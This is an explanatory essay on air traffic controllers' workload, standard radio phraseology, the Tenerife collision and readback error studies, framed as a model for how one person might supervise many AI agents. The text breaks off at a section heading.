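# Standard phraseology and procedures in air traffic control, and their use for supervising many AI agents

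## What limits the number of aircraft one controller can handle

Air traffic controllers work from the ground to keep aircraft a safe distance apart and traffic orderly. Each controller, alone or in a small team, is responsible for one sector, a block of airspace with a floor and a ceiling, and talks to every pilot in it on one shared radio frequency. A radar display shows where the aircraft are and labels each with a data block, a short coded text with details such as its call sign (its name on the radio), altitude and speed. Controllers give pilots clearances, which authorize them to fly under stated conditions, such as an assigned altitude or route.

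A controller handles an aircraft only while it is in the controller's sector. The pilot calls in, usually giving the aircraft's altitude, and the controller acknowledges. The controller then gives instructions. The pilot repeats each one aloud (the readback), and the controller compares the repetition with the original (the hearback). Near the boundary, the controller transfers the aircraft to the next controller (the handoff) and tells the pilot which frequency to use next. *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009) describes a sector near Chicago whose controllers took aircraft from neighbouring sectors, brought them down to 8,000 feet along arrival routes or on assigned headings, and passed them to approach control.

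That Chicago sector belongs to en route control, which covers the long middle of a flight. Approach controllers take over near the destination and put arrivals in line for a runway. Departure controllers take aircraft just after takeoff and direct their climb towards the en route sectors.

### The attention budget

Every aircraft takes up some of the controller's time. The controller talks to the pilot, checks what the pilot reads back, and continually scans the display to see that the aircraft are doing what their pilots agreed to do. The controller also has to call or message other controllers about traffic coming their way. Sometimes two flight paths converge, and the controller must work out which aircraft to move and where.

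The budget that follows from this is simple:

$$\text{load} = \text{arrival rate} \times \text{attention cost per aircraft}$$

If an aircraft enters a sector every 100 seconds and needs 60 seconds of the controller's attention in total, the controller is busy 60 percent of the time. If each aircraft needed only 30 seconds, the controller could accept one every 50 seconds and be no busier. Andrews and Welch (2009) calculate the load from resolving conflicts between aircraft in the same way, multiplying the rate of conflicts by the mean time a controller needs for each. They say a sector reaches capacity as this load approaches one.

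In practice, a controller's workload has to stay some way below full capacity because aircraft do not arrive evenly. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with random arrivals and one server, the average wait is as long as one average job when the server is busy half the time, four jobs at 80 percent, and nine at 90 percent. Aircraft cannot stop and wait their turn, so a controller needs more slack than a clerk at a counter.

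The number of aircraft on the display at once is the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one stays. If an aircraft arrives every two minutes and stays for 15 minutes, the controller has seven or eight to look after.

### How much of the time goes on the radio

Talking and listening are the easiest parts of a controller's workload to measure, because control facilities record their frequencies. In *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance*, Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2006) analysed some 52 hours of recordings for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States. The recordings were made at the five busiest approach and departure facilities in the contiguous states, at peak periods between October 2003 and February 2004. A new aircraft came on frequency every 86 seconds in the approach sectors and every 66 seconds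 in the departure ones. There were about 13 messages per aircraft from first call to handoff, including the controllers' landline calls to one another. For radio messages alone, the report's totals work out at 14.7 per aircraft on approach and 9.7 per departing aircraft.

The same report gives airtime as about 76 seconds per aircraft, but this figure is the average interval between aircraft, with approach and departure pooled and silences included. Dividing the total length of the recordings by the 2,479 aircraft on them gives 76 seconds. The figure cannot be talk time, because with departures 66 seconds apart, the frequency would then be in use about 115 percent of the time.

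*Terminal Radar Approach Control*, a companion study by Prinzo and McClellan (2005), timed nearly 8,000 transmissions from the busiest quarter-hours at the same five facilities. Each transmission occupied the frequency for 2.82 seconds on average. The airtime in the first two rows below is that average multiplied by the number of radio messages per aircraft. The en route row comes from 51 hours of recordings that Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix drew from five en route centers in 2006. They reported 28 seconds of airtime per aircraft, which fits the message count at just under three seconds a message.

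| Type of control | Radio messages per aircraft | One new aircraft every | Airtime per aircraft | Share of time the frequency is in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 14.7 | 86 s | about 42 s | 48% |
| Departure | 9.7 | 66 s | about 27 s | 41% |
| En route | 9.6 | 124 s | about 28 s | 23% |

An approach controller thus spends almost half of a peak period speaking or listening to a pilot. These figures are averages over several hours, and the busiest stretches are well above them. In the quarter-hours that Prinzo and McClellan timed, an aircraft came on frequency every 55 seconds in approach and every 46 seconds in departure. Their tables imply that approach frequencies were in use about 67 percent of the time and departure frequencies about 56 percent. Pilots and controllers at New York approach made 1,355 transmissions in one hour of tape, or one every 2.7 seconds.

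The en route average is harder to interpret because it combines very different sectors. At Los Angeles, an aircraft came on frequency every 80 seconds. At New York and Oakland, where the recordings covered sectors off the Atlantic coast and towards the Pacific, the interval was nearly four minutes. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) found heavier use in ten one-hour samples from June 2016. The frequency was occupied 35 percent of the time on average, ranging from 21 to 64 percent. The busiest hours had dense or complex traffic, turbulence, or aircraft steering around weather. Pilots therefore had the most trouble making a call when they were most likely to want a new route or a smoother altitude.

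A crowded frequency can also add work, because when two people transmit at once, one or both messages may be lost and have to be repeated. Prinzo and McClellan found such collisions, or messages missing their first words, in only 1.16 percent of transmissions. Aircraft with at least one disruption exchanged an average of 14.5 messages, compared with 9.9 for the others. Repeated messages must account for part of that gap, but an aircraft that exchanges more messages also has more chances to suffer a disruption, so the gap overstates how many extra messages disruptions cause.

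### The load beyond the radio

Controllers can be busy even when the radio is silent, so airtime alone does not measure their workload. At Kansas City the radio was silent for almost two-thirds of the time, but this does not mean the controllers could have handled three times the traffic. Adding airtime to the time spent on other tasks does not give the total workload either, because a controller can scan the display while a pilot is talking. The tapes record some of the coordination with other controllers, but not scanning or thinking. The FAA's approach and departure recordings contain about three landline messages for every four aircraft, and the en route recordings have almost exactly the same ratio.

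Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory have tried to get at the whole load by a different road. Welch, Andrews and colleagues (2007), in *Macroscopic Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity*, define a sector's design capacity as the most traffic its controller team can safely handle in ideal weather and normal flow. The model they built to estimate it divides the controller's work into four kinds. *Analytical Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity* (2011), a set of slides on a later version, has the formula, where the load *G* is a fraction of the controller's time:

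$$G = G_b + \tau_t\frac{N}{T} + \tau_r\frac{N}{P} + \tau_c\,\frac{2N^2}{Q}M_h M_v V_{21}$$

*N* is the number of aircraft in the sector. The first term, $G_b$, is background work that does not depend on traffic. The second is the work of accepting aircraft and handing them off. *T* is the average time an aircraft stays in the sector, so $N/T$ is the arrival rate, and $\tau_t$ is the controller time each crossing takes. The third is recurring work, such as scanning and monitoring, which takes $\tau_r$ per aircraft every *P* seconds. The last is the work of resolving conflicts, each of which takes $\tau_c$. Conflicts become more frequent as the sector's volume *Q* shrinks, as the horizontal and vertical miss distances $M_h$ and $M_v$ grow, and as the average closing speed $V_{21}$ rises.

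The squared *N* in the last term matters most. Doubling the number of aircraft doubles the scanning and the boundary crossings but quadruples the conflicts, because every aircraft can conflict with every other. Each aircraft therefore takes more of the controller's attention as the sector fills.

This limits how many aircraft a controller can add by saving time on routine work. In an invented example, a sector has ten aircraft, routine work fills 60 percent of the controller's time, conflicts fill 20 percent, and 80 percent is the most anyone considers safe. If routine work took half as long for each aircraft, the sector could hold about 14 aircraft before the load returned to 80 percent. That is a good gain but well short of 20, because conflicts among 14 aircraft would take up nearly 40 percent of the controller's time.

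*Applications of a macroscopic model for en route sector capacity* estimated the task times by fitting the formula to the highest traffic counts observed in hundreds of sectors (blocks of airspace) in the northeastern United States, rather than by timing controllers directly. This works if the busiest observed traffic was close to the most the controllers could handle. The fit will understate the capacity of sectors where demand never came close to that limit.

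The model's general form is easier to accept than its exact values, and it explains why the number of aircraft alone is a poor guide to workload. *Methods to Describe Sector Capacity* gives an illustrative limit of 20 aircraft when traffic is only flying through the sector, and 14 when many aircraft are arriving or departing. *Analytical Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity in Convective Weather* (Cho, Welch and Underhill, 2011) traces the effect of storms through three of the model's terms: less usable airspace means more conflicts, rerouting adds recurring work, and shorter stays in the sector mean more frequent coordination.

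### Which costs the standard devices reduce

Much of a controller's routine work follows forms settled in advance. One of these is phraseology, the prescribed words and word order for routine radio messages. It reduces the time a controller spends talking, because there is less to say, and the time spent checking, because the controller knows roughly what the correct readback will sound like before the pilot begins it.

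A standard route reduces the number of instructions a controller has to give. It is a published departure or arrival path, often with altitudes and speeds, that the controller assigns by name. In the approach recordings of Prinzo and colleagues, headings, speeds and altitudes made up 59 percent of the items that controllers transmitted. In the departure recordings, headings and altitudes alone made up 59 percent. Standard routes could replace many of these items, but not all, because controllers also use headings and speeds to adjust the spacing between particular aircraft, which a path published in advance cannot do.

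Letters of agreement reduce coordination between controllers. These written agreements set out how traffic passes between air traffic units, so controllers do not need a separate conversation about each aircraft. A controller must still radio each pilot to change to the next frequency. Lennertz and colleagues found that frequency changes and replies to pilots checking in made up 61 percent of all controller transmissions at Kansas City. The FAA planned to send many frequency changes as text messages from 2019. This frees the radio, but a controller still has to send each message and a pilot has to read it.

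Coordination may not be the best place to save time. Welch (2013) held that it dominates the load in most sectors, and noted that the FAA based its traffic alerts on handoff work alone. Using a revised model, Welch (2015) concluded that conflict work dominates in very small sectors, and that new aids for conflicts and recurring tasks would do more good than aids for handoffs. If that is right, the three devices mainly reduce the part of the load that grows in proportion to traffic. They do less to reduce the part that grows with the square of traffic, except where published routes keep streams of traffic apart from the start.

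An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. A supervisor is the person responsible for the work of several agents running at once. Each agent takes some of the supervisor's time for instructions, checks, monitoring, coordination and problems. As in an air traffic sector, the number of agents one person can supervise therefore depends on how often the agents need attention and for how long each time.

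## Giving instructions in fixed words

A routine instruction is a short sentence whose parts come in a set order, such as "United fifty-six, maintain one eight zero knots until DEPOT." The call sign comes first, so every pilot on the frequency knows within about a second whether to keep listening. The verb then gives the action, and the value, the unit and a limit follow. Here the limit is DEPOT, the named point where the speed restriction ends. Many instructions have no limit, but the order stays much the same.

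Two organisations set most of the wording relevant here. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, publishes phraseology for use worldwide. The FAA publishes its own version for American controllers in Order 7110.65, their working handbook. The two agree on most points, but their differences complicate any count of how often people break the rules.

### Anchor words and numbers

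Much of what controllers send is numbers, and a number alone can be ambiguous. Prinzo and colleagues give the example of "3-5-0", which a pilot could take for a heading, an altitude or a speed. They call the words that show which one is meant "anchors".

| Instruction | Anchor | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|
| "Fly heading three five zero" | heading | points the aircraft ten degrees west of north |
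| "Climb and maintain flight level three five zero" | climb and maintain, flight level | climbs to about 35,000 feet |
| "Maintain three five zero knots" | knots | holds that speed |

An anchor also limits what can sensibly follow it. After "heading", a pilot expects three digits no higher than 360. After "squawk", the instruction to set the code that identifies the aircraft on radar, a pilot expects four digits, none above seven. A number outside these limits is obviously wrong, even to someone who doesn't know the right one.

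Controllers pronounce most digits separately, so 12,000 feet is "one two thousand" and a heading of 40 degrees is "zero four zero". They say "niner" for nine, which is harder to mistake for five on a poor radio. They call letters Alfa, Bravo, Charlie and so on. FAA controllers group the digits of airline flight numbers, as in "Southwest nine forty-three", but ICAO's general rule is to pronounce those digits separately too.

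Small words can be misheard as digits. *Putting It Into Words* (Werfelman, 2012), a magazine article on an international survey, gives the example of "cleared to seven thousand", which a pilot may hear as "cleared two-seven thousand". The FAA's "descend and maintain seven thousand" avoids the problem by omitting "to", but ICAO's standard wording for a descent still includes it.

Pilots often leave anchors out when they repeat an instruction, usually without harm. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity*, found at least one anchor missing from 66 percent of 3,799 readbacks in en route sectors. A pilot who repeats the frequency 119.25 as "one one nine two five" has dropped the word "point", but all the frequencies in use there have three digits before the decimal point, so the controller knows where it belongs. But "down to two five zero" could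 mean a speed of 250 knots or an altitude of 25,000 feet, and pilots used it for both. A speaker can safely omit an anchor only when the situation already rules out the other readings, and the speaker may misjudge that.

### Reserved words and the Tenerife collision

Some words have only one permitted use. "Roger" means that the speaker has received the whole of the last transmission. It does not mean "yes" or commit the speaker to doing anything. A speaker who will comply with an instruction says "wilco". The best-known restriction, on the word "take-off", stems from the deadliest accident in aviation history.

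On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on the runway at Los Rodeos airport, Tenerife, and 583 people died. The KLM aircraft was at one end of the runway, ready to depart, and the Pan Am aircraft was taxiing towards it. Low cloud hid the aircraft from each other and from the tower.

The controller gave the KLM crew a route clearance, which told them where to fly after departure but did not permit them to depart. The clearance included a right turn "after take-off." The KLM first officer read it back and added, "we are now at take-off." The aircraft was already moving. The controller understood him to mean that the aircraft was in position and waiting, and answered "OK". After a pause, the controller told the crew to stand by for take-off. At almost the same moment, the Pan Am crew radioed that they were still on the runway. The transmissions overlapped, and the KLM crew heard a shrill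 noise over part of them.

The Spanish investigators concluded that the KLM captain's actions were the fundamental cause. He took off without clearance, did not stop when the Pan Am crew reported their position, and assured his flight engineer that the other aircraft had left the runway. The investigators listed inadequate language as a contributing factor. They also criticised the tower's "OK", but considered it irrelevant to the outcome because the take-off had begun about six and a half seconds earlier. They recommended, among other measures, that controllers keep the word "take-off" out of route clearances and leave enough time between the route clearance and the take-off clearance.

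The present rules follow that advice. Controllers use "take-off" only to clear an aircraft for take-off or to cancel that clearance. For everything else ICAO prescribes "departure" or "airborne", and the FAA suggests words such as "depart". If the rule had been in force at Tenerife, it would have kept the word out of the route clearance, and the first officer's phrase would have sounded odd enough to question. Nobody can say whether this would have stopped the captain, who was already accelerating. But when controllers used "take-off" in several kinds of message, pilots who heard it learned little about whether they were cleared to take off. Under the present rules, they can tell that the message is about that clearance, provided that nobody uses the word casually.

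### Few long messages or many short ones

Even with fixed wording, a controller has to decide how many instructions to send at once. Prinzo and colleagues describe controllers on crowded frequencies combining instructions into longer messages so that they need to transmit less often. The pilot may then forget or confuse part of the message. Spoken words begin to fade from memory after about two seconds unless the listener rehearses them, and an average transmission already lasts nearly three seconds.

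Prinzo and her colleagues used the same basic method in both studies to measure this risk. They matched each controller message with the pilot's reply and scored the message for length and complexity. Length was the number of topics, such as heading, altitude or speed. Complexity was the number of pieces of information, with a point for nearly every anchor, direction, place name and spoken part of a number. "Descend and maintain four thousand" and "Descend and maintain three thousand five hundred" each contain one topic, but the first scores four for complexity and the second scores six.

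The researchers could score the replies to 11,159 messages in the approach and departure recordings. The table shows how often the readback was faulty. The last column divides that rate by the number of topics in the message, because a controller who puts fewer topics in each message must send more messages.

| Topics in the message | Messages with a faulty readback | Faulty readbacks per 100 topics sent |
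|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 6.1% | 3.1 |
| 3 | 8.5% | 2.8 |
| 4 | 25.7% | 6.4 |

The message error rate rises with every added topic, but the rate per topic does not rise until the fourth. On these figures, a controller with three topics gains no accuracy by sending them separately. With four, sending two messages of two topics each would cut the chance of at least one faulty readback from 26 percent to about 12 percent, if errors in the two messages were independent.

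Complexity showed a similar threshold. The error rate stayed at 7 percent or below up to a complexity score of 10, then reached 19 percent at 13 and 37 percent at 16. But complexity is a weak predictor of errors in any single message. Its correlation with errors was about 0.2, so it accounts for roughly 4 percent of the variation.

Some of the jump in errors at four topics may also come from the pilot's workload rather than the length of the message. Length made a clear difference only in approach control, where a four-topic message is often the final clearance to land by instruments. One such message in the recordings scored 23 and contained a turn, a distance, an altitude at which to cross a named point, the approach clearance and a speed to hold. Pilots receive messages like this while they are also configuring the aircraft and preparing to land, and the recordings do not show how many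 of the errors come from workload and how many from length.

In the en route study, pilots also made more errors when messages contained more topics. But higher complexity only led them to leave out more words. It had no statistically reliable effect on substitutions, such as reading back flight level 240 for 230, or on transpositions, such as 21,000 for 12,000.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the scoring. The approach study counted omissions as readback errors, and they made up 64 percent of the total. The en route study counted them separately. If complexity mainly causes pilots to leave words out, it will look harmful in the first study and fairly harmless in the second. When the approach researchers also tried a more lenient scoring that forgave partial numbers and some missing anchors, the overall error rate fell from 6.2 to 1.3 percent.

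Prinzo and colleagues used the en route results to recommend at most three topics per message, with route clearances sent on their own. The limit of three is plausible, but their recordings hardly test it, because only about 65 of the 4,261 en route messages had three or more topics. Some 84 percent had one topic and 14 percent had two. Errors begin to rise at two topics according to the report's summary, but above two according to its results. The case for three rests more on the laboratory studies of memory they cite and on the jump in errors from three topics to four in the approach data.

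No single limit can fit every message, because familiarity also matters. Prinzo and colleagues cite an experiment by Rantanen and Kokayeff (2002), in which airline pilots copied down 28 recorded clearances. The number of elements had no apparent relation to accuracy. The pilots reproduced about 92 percent of one clearance with eight elements but failed on another with only two. Knowing the local place names and the usual procedures seemed to matter more. A long message that contains what the pilot expects may therefore be easier to get right than a short, unexpected one, which is one way standard procedures make standard wording more effective.

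Short messages probably do not save radio time, though their advocates suggest they do. Faulty readbacks can lead to repeats, which take up the frequency, and splitting a four-topic message into two messages of two topics each lowers the chance of a faulty readback by about 14 percentage points. As a rough calculation, if every faulty readback led to a further exchange of two average transmissions, or nearly six seconds, the split would save about 0.8 seconds on average. But the controller and the pilot would each have to say the call sign once more, which probably takes about two seconds in total. The long message therefore uses less airtime, and controllers who combine instructions may be judging that correctly. The argument for shorter messages is that a pilot who misses an altitude can end up in the wrong place, which takes the controller far more than two seconds to deal with.

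Talking faster is the other way to save time. Cardosi, Falzarano and Han (1998) reported that 5 percent of controllers' instructions led to a readback error or a request to repeat at 156 words a minute, and 12 percent did at 210. Barshi and Farris (2013) found that speed alone may not explain such problems, but their participants were undergraduates who were not using aviation phraseology. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, recommends no more than 100 words a minute. A controller who slowed from 156 to 100 would take over 50 percent longer to say the same words, which makes this advice hard to follow on a busy frequency.

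It is also hard to follow in heavy traffic, when it matters most. *An Analysis of Voice Communication in a Simulated Approach Control Environment* (Prinzo, 1998) cites earlier work showing that people talk louder and faster as a task becomes more complex. Heavy traffic thus pushes controllers to send longer messages and speak faster, and leaves them less time to deal with the resulting errors.

### How far real speech departs from the standard

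Controllers and pilots do not always use the prescribed words. Prinzo compared tapes from two approach control facilities with recordings of a simulation in which 24 experienced controllers from the same facilities handled light and heavy traffic. Her team divided each transmission into elements, such as a call sign or a heading instruction, and checked each one against the FAA handbook of the time. On the field tapes, 40 percent of the controllers' elements contained at least one irregularity, compared with 19 percent in the simulator.

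These numbers sound worse than they are because the coding scheme counted even small deviations. It covered omitted, substituted and extra words, digits grouped when they should have been separate, stammers, slurred words and "uh". "Verify heading" counted as an irregularity because the prescribed phrase is "say heading", and so did "you can expect" in place of "expect". Few pilots would misunderstand either phrase. The coding was also inexact, since two coders agreed on 98 percent of the divisions between elements but on only 81 percent of the irregularities within them.

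In an earlier analysis that Prinzo summarises, 59 percent of pilots' elements were irregular, compared with 40 percent of controllers'. The communication problems on those tapes reduced efficiency somewhat but did not bring any aircraft too close together. That is reassuring, but a few hours of tape would probably not include such an event even if loose wording made it more common.

The difference between the field and the simulator is more informative. A computer played most of the pilots, using a speech recognition program that needed exact phraseology. At work, a controller might shorten "November four three Charlie" to "four three Charlie", and the pilot would still answer. When controllers did this in the simulator, the program often failed to recognise the call sign and they had to repeat the whole message. They soon learned to say it in full. Practice with the program, a note at the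 workstation about using the standard phrases, and the knowledge that cameras were recording them also encouraged good habits. We can't tell from the study how much each factor contributed, but experienced controllers can halve their irregularities when they have reason to, so at least some of their irregularities on the job are a choice.

That choice is often sensible, because people who share a language and can see or guess the situation do not need every word, and omitting some frees the radio. It becomes dangerous when some listeners share less. In the en route recordings, some pilots read back "one one niner point zero" as "nineteen zip" or "nineteen nothing". Prinzo and colleagues worried less about the controller than about other pilots on the frequency, particularly those with limited English, who might not understand what the speaker was about to do.

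The international survey reported by Werfelman covers far more people but is less precise. IATA ran it with the international federations of pilots and controllers, and 2,070 airline pilots and 568 controllers answered anonymously. Of the pilots, 44 percent said they encountered non-ICAO phraseology at least once on every flight. A majority of the controllers said they encountered it at least once a day, while 12 percent said they never did. Official reports would miss most of these lapses, since 42 percent of the pilots never reported them and most said they did so only when safety was directly affected.

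Respondents singled out North America more than any other region, perhaps partly because the survey took ICAO's wording as its standard. One common complaint was about how people in the United States say call signs, but an American controller who says "nine forty-three" instead of "nine four three" is following the FAA's rule. Conversely, Prinzo's approach study classed "decimal", the ICAO word, as nonstandard in a radio frequency because Americans say "point". Some of the recorded irregularities therefore come from differences between the two standards, and more discipline would not remove them.

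Pilots also complained about problems that a list of approved words cannot solve. They were more likely to misunderstand when controllers put several instructions into one transmission, and more so when the controllers spoke quickly. One pilot objected that speeds, headings and altitudes came in a different order from one message to the next. Another common complaint was that local crews and controllers used their own language on a frequency shared with foreign crews, who then could not tell what the surrounding aircraft were doing. This can happen even when the wording is standard in the local language. Forty-six percent of the controllers said they used a language other than English at least some of the time.

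The survey collected opinions and recollections and did not measure rates. The people who answered may have been those with the strongest views, and no one checked how often a reported lapse led to a misunderstanding. According to the published report, language problems seldom appear among the causes of accidents. They might still cause many small delays and repeats that no accident investigator would examine.

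### What is known about the effect on workload

All this evidence concerns errors, irregularities and complaints. None of these studies compares controllers' workload under fixed and free wording, so the effect of phraseology on the number of aircraft a controller can handle remains an inference.

In a constructed example, fixed wording can save a lot of radio time. The speed instruction to United 56 at the start of this section takes nine words. "United fifty-six, I'd like you to keep your speed at one eighty until you get to DEPOT" takes 17. At 156 words a minute, the extra eight words take about three seconds. An approach controller makes about seven transmissions to each aircraft, so if each transmission were eight words longer, each aircraft would need about 22 more seconds of radio time.

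That comparison, however, makes the standard look better than it is, because busy controllers left to themselves would more likely say "one eighty to DEPOT". Prinzo's field tapes contain many omissions, including shortened call signs and frequency changes that don't give the frequency. For people who already understand each other, the prescribed wording can be longer than the natural one. If it still saves the controller effort, it must do so in other ways, such as preventing misunderstandings, reducing the thought needed to phrase an instruction, and making readbacks easier to check. None of these studies timed any of those effects.

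On some routes, controllers and pilots exchange typed messages by data link, mostly from a fixed list but with room for free text. In the IATA survey, 87 percent of pilots reported no communication problems with the system. Werfelman notes that those who did complain most often mentioned the number and length of free-text messages, unknown abbreviations, nonstandard phrases, and ambiguous clearances tied to a time or place. This suggests that free text causes more than its share of the problems, but controllers may use it mainly for unusual requests that would be difficult in any wording.

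Prinzo's simulation came close to a proper test of how standard phraseology affects radio time and workload. It had experienced controllers, realistic traffic and two levels of traffic density, but it had no comparison sessions in which the same controllers handled the same traffic in their own words. Such sessions were impossible because the speech recognition program could recognize only standard phraseology.

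## Checking that an instruction was heard and carried out

Suppose a controller tells a pilot to descend and maintain 12,000 feet. If the readback differs from the instruction, the controller repeats the instruction and listens to a second readback. Once the readback matches, the controller turns to other aircraft, then glances back to see whether the altitude in the data block has started to fall. The aircraft may take several minutes to reach 12,000 feet, but the controller attends to it for only a few seconds of that time.

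A controller can catch a pilot who misheard an instruction by listening to the readback, and a pilot who heard correctly but did something else by watching the display. The display also gives the controller a later chance to catch an error they missed in the readback. Cardosi (1994), in *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, describes a controller who gave a departing pilot a heading of 135 degrees and a take-off clearance from runway 12. The pilot mixed up the numbers and read back a heading of 120. The controller did not notice, and later had to correct the aircraft's course.

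### Comparing a reply with a known answer

A controller who has just said "descend and maintain one two thousand" knows what the pilot should read back. The controller can check whether the call sign, the type of instruction and the number each match, without having to work out what the pilot means.

A looser reply takes more work to check. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) quotes an exchange at Kennedy airport in New York. The ground controller, who directs aircraft on the taxiways, told a pilot to follow another aircraft, cross runway 31 left and monitor the tower's frequency. The pilot replied that he would follow the other aircraft down taxiway K to runway 4 left, and gave the frequency as "nineteen one", but did not mention the crossing. The controller accepted this, presumably because the route to runway 4 left made the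 crossing obvious. Someone who knows the airport can easily infer this, but a fixed reply would have made the inference unnecessary.

None of these studies timed the difference, so the saving in attention is a plausible guess. Getting that saving also takes radio time, because pilots have to repeat much of what controllers say, and corrections take more. Another pilot at Kennedy, told to cross runway 31 left, read back "one three left" twice before getting it right. Kennedy has runways with both names, so the controller had to correct the error. The exchange took six transmissions instead of two. At the average of 2.8 seconds measured in approach control, the extra four would take about 11 seconds.

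Many messages get no readback, and practice varies with the type of control. In the en route recordings from 2006, Prinzo and colleagues found a full readback after 81 percent of controller messages and a partial one after 9 percent. Pilots answered 3 percent with only an acknowledgement such as "roger" and did not answer nearly 4 percent. On Cardosi's tower tapes, pilots read back 28 percent of messages in full and 37 percent in part. They only acknowledged 27 percent, and answered 7 percent by clicking the microphone. After a "roger" or a click, the controller knows that the pilot received something, but not what the pilot heard.

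A pilot who is unsure of an instruction can ask the controller to repeat it. Such requests were about four times as common on the tower tapes as wrong readbacks (78 against 19). Prinzo and colleagues counted 112 requests on the en route recordings, many of them about routes and place names. They recommended that controllers repeat the names of all points, locations and other identifiers, and spell them out if necessary, such as "Charlie Oscar Bravo Alfa Delta" for the point COBAD. Asking requires another transmission from the controller, but it is safer than guessing. According to Cardosi, some pilots read back their best guess and rely on the controller to correct it.

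### How many readbacks are wrong

Published error rates for readbacks range from under 1 percent to 71 percent, mostly because researchers counted different things as errors. The table includes only replies in which the pilot gave a different number, direction, place or instruction from the controller's.

| Recordings | Hours | Controller messages checked | Wrong replies | Share of messages | Wrong replies per hour |
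|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower, published 1994 | 48 | 8,444 | 19 | 0.2% | 0.4 |
| En route, published 1993 | 47 | 3,576 | 27 | 0.8% | 0.6 |
| En route, recorded 2006 | 51 | 4,261 | 151 | 3.5% | 3.0 |

The tower controllers sent about 176 substantive messages an hour, so an error rate well below 1 percent could still mean an error every two hours or so. Chen and colleagues cite a general figure from later work by Cardosi's group of about one readback error per hour on each frequency. This is a fair round number for all types of control together, but it is more than double the rate on the tower tapes.

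The 71 percent is the share of the 3,799 full or partial readbacks in the 2006 recordings that Prinzo and colleagues classed as faulty. They call these readbacks "pilot responses" in their summary, which is a little misleading because the count leaves out pilots who answered only "roger", asked a question or said nothing. As a share of all 4,261 controller messages, the figure would be 64 percent.

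Readbacks that left something out but contained no wrong information made up 67.4 of the 71 percentage points. Nearly all of these lacked only an anchor word, such as "point" in a radio frequency. Pilots dropped a digit without making any other kind of error in only 53 of the 3,799 readbacks. The remaining 4.0 points were the 151 readbacks with a substituted or transposed item, most of which also left something out.

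Even the 4 percent probably overstates how often pilots misunderstood. Prinzo and colleagues say that an improperly phrased readback with the right information is not an error, yet they scored "nineteen zip" for 119.0 as a substitution. They also scored "nineteen thousand" for flight level 190 as a substitution, although both mean about 19,000 feet. The 2006 recordings were made in busy periods with many international flights, while about half of the older tapes were made in moderate traffic. The rise from 0.8 to 3.5 percent in the table is therefore poor evidence that pilots became less accurate.

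Some omissions do matter because they change the meaning of the readback. AVweb's *Misheard Mistakes* gives the example of a pilot cleared to fly the HURCN TWO departure, a published route with several points and altitude limits, who left out "TWO" when reading the clearance back. HURCN is also the name of a single point, so the readback described a flight straight to that point, without the rest of the route or its limits. The pilot may have meant the right thing, but the controller had to correct the readback before the aircraft left.

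Controllers seem to draw a similar line between harmless and harmful differences. Chen and colleagues examined 150 exchanges between pilots and ground controllers at Kennedy. Controllers did not object when pilots changed the order of items, dropped "left" or "right" from taxi instructions, or left out the next frequency. Even "see ya" could be enough to acknowledge a frequency change. But controllers insisted on a correction in three exchanges, in which the pilot had given a wrong runway, taxiway or frequency. However, a controller who said nothing may have failed to hear a difference rather than accepted it.

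### How many errors controllers miss

Controllers missed seven of the 19 wrong readbacks (37 percent) on Cardosi's tower tapes, but only three of 27 (11 percent) on the en route tapes published in 1993. Chen and colleagues give 40 percent for this line of research and incorrectly say that the en route results were similar. The tower and en route rates are both imprecise because the tapes contained so few wrong readbacks. Standard 95 percent confidence intervals are about 19 to 59 percent for the tower and 4 to 28 percent for en route.

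Chen and colleagues also mention a study of approach control in which 6 percent of readbacks were faulty and controllers left 92 percent of the faults uncorrected. They attribute these figures to Prinzo's en route report, but the 6 percent matches her earlier approach study, which counted omissions as errors. Many of the uncorrected faults were therefore probably missing words. Prinzo and her colleagues suggested that controllers may save their corrections for readbacks that could affect safety or the flow of traffic. Ignoring a missing "point" is a sensible choice and should not be counted as a failure to catch an error.

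Controllers miss readback errors partly because the errors are rare. The tower tapes had 19 errors in about 5,500 readbacks, so a controller who assumed that every readback was correct would be right more than 99 percent of the time. The trade magazine Wings describes a controller who clears aircraft down to "one-zero thousand" 15 or 20 times an hour and begins to hear the expected answer whether or not the pilot gives it. The wrong number may differ from the right one by a single syllable, and the controller may be hearing it over a noisy radio while another controller phones about the next aircraft. Cardosi adds that the controller may already be attending to the next message while the pilot is still reading back the last one.

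Expectation affects pilots too. In one of Cardosi's examples, a controller told a pilot to change to runway 16 left, but the pilot read back a landing clearance for 16 right. The controller had paused around the words "change runway" but had not stressed them. The pilot had prepared to land on 16 right and heard everything correctly except the runway.

Predictable wording makes a readback quick to check, but it also makes it easy for the controller to stop checking. Looser wording would not fix this. In the take-off clearance that a pilot misread as heading 120, the controller had given the heading and the runway before the words "cleared for takeoff". Cardosi thought this unusual order might have contributed both to the pilot's mistake and to the controller's failure to notice it.

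The controller also has to check who is answering. In 81 exchanges on the tower tapes, the pilot replied with a different call sign from the one the controller had used, and in over half of these neither side corrected it. Nearly all were slips in which both call signs referred to the same aircraft. But in one case, two flights of the same airline, 218 and 1018, were approaching the same runway, and 1018 accepted a landing clearance the controller had given to 218. Flight 218 was ahead and landed without incident, but a controller who compared only the words of the clearance would not have noticed the problem.

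Chen and colleagues estimated that one runway incursion, in which an aircraft is on a runway without authorization, occurs for every 163,000 missed readback errors. They used an earlier estimate that such errors contributed to 129 incursions at American airports over six years. Their arithmetic implies 500 towers with two frequencies each, and one readback error per hour on every frequency, day and night. But Cardosi's recordings came from moderate and busy periods, and many towers are quiet or closed at night. Using the tower tapes' rate of seven missed errors in 48 hours would raise the estimate to about one incursion per 60,000 missed errors, before any allowance for quiet hours. The risk is still small, partly because many errors concern minor matters and partly because somebody usually notices when an aircraft goes the wrong way.

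### When the readback is right and the aircraft turns the wrong way

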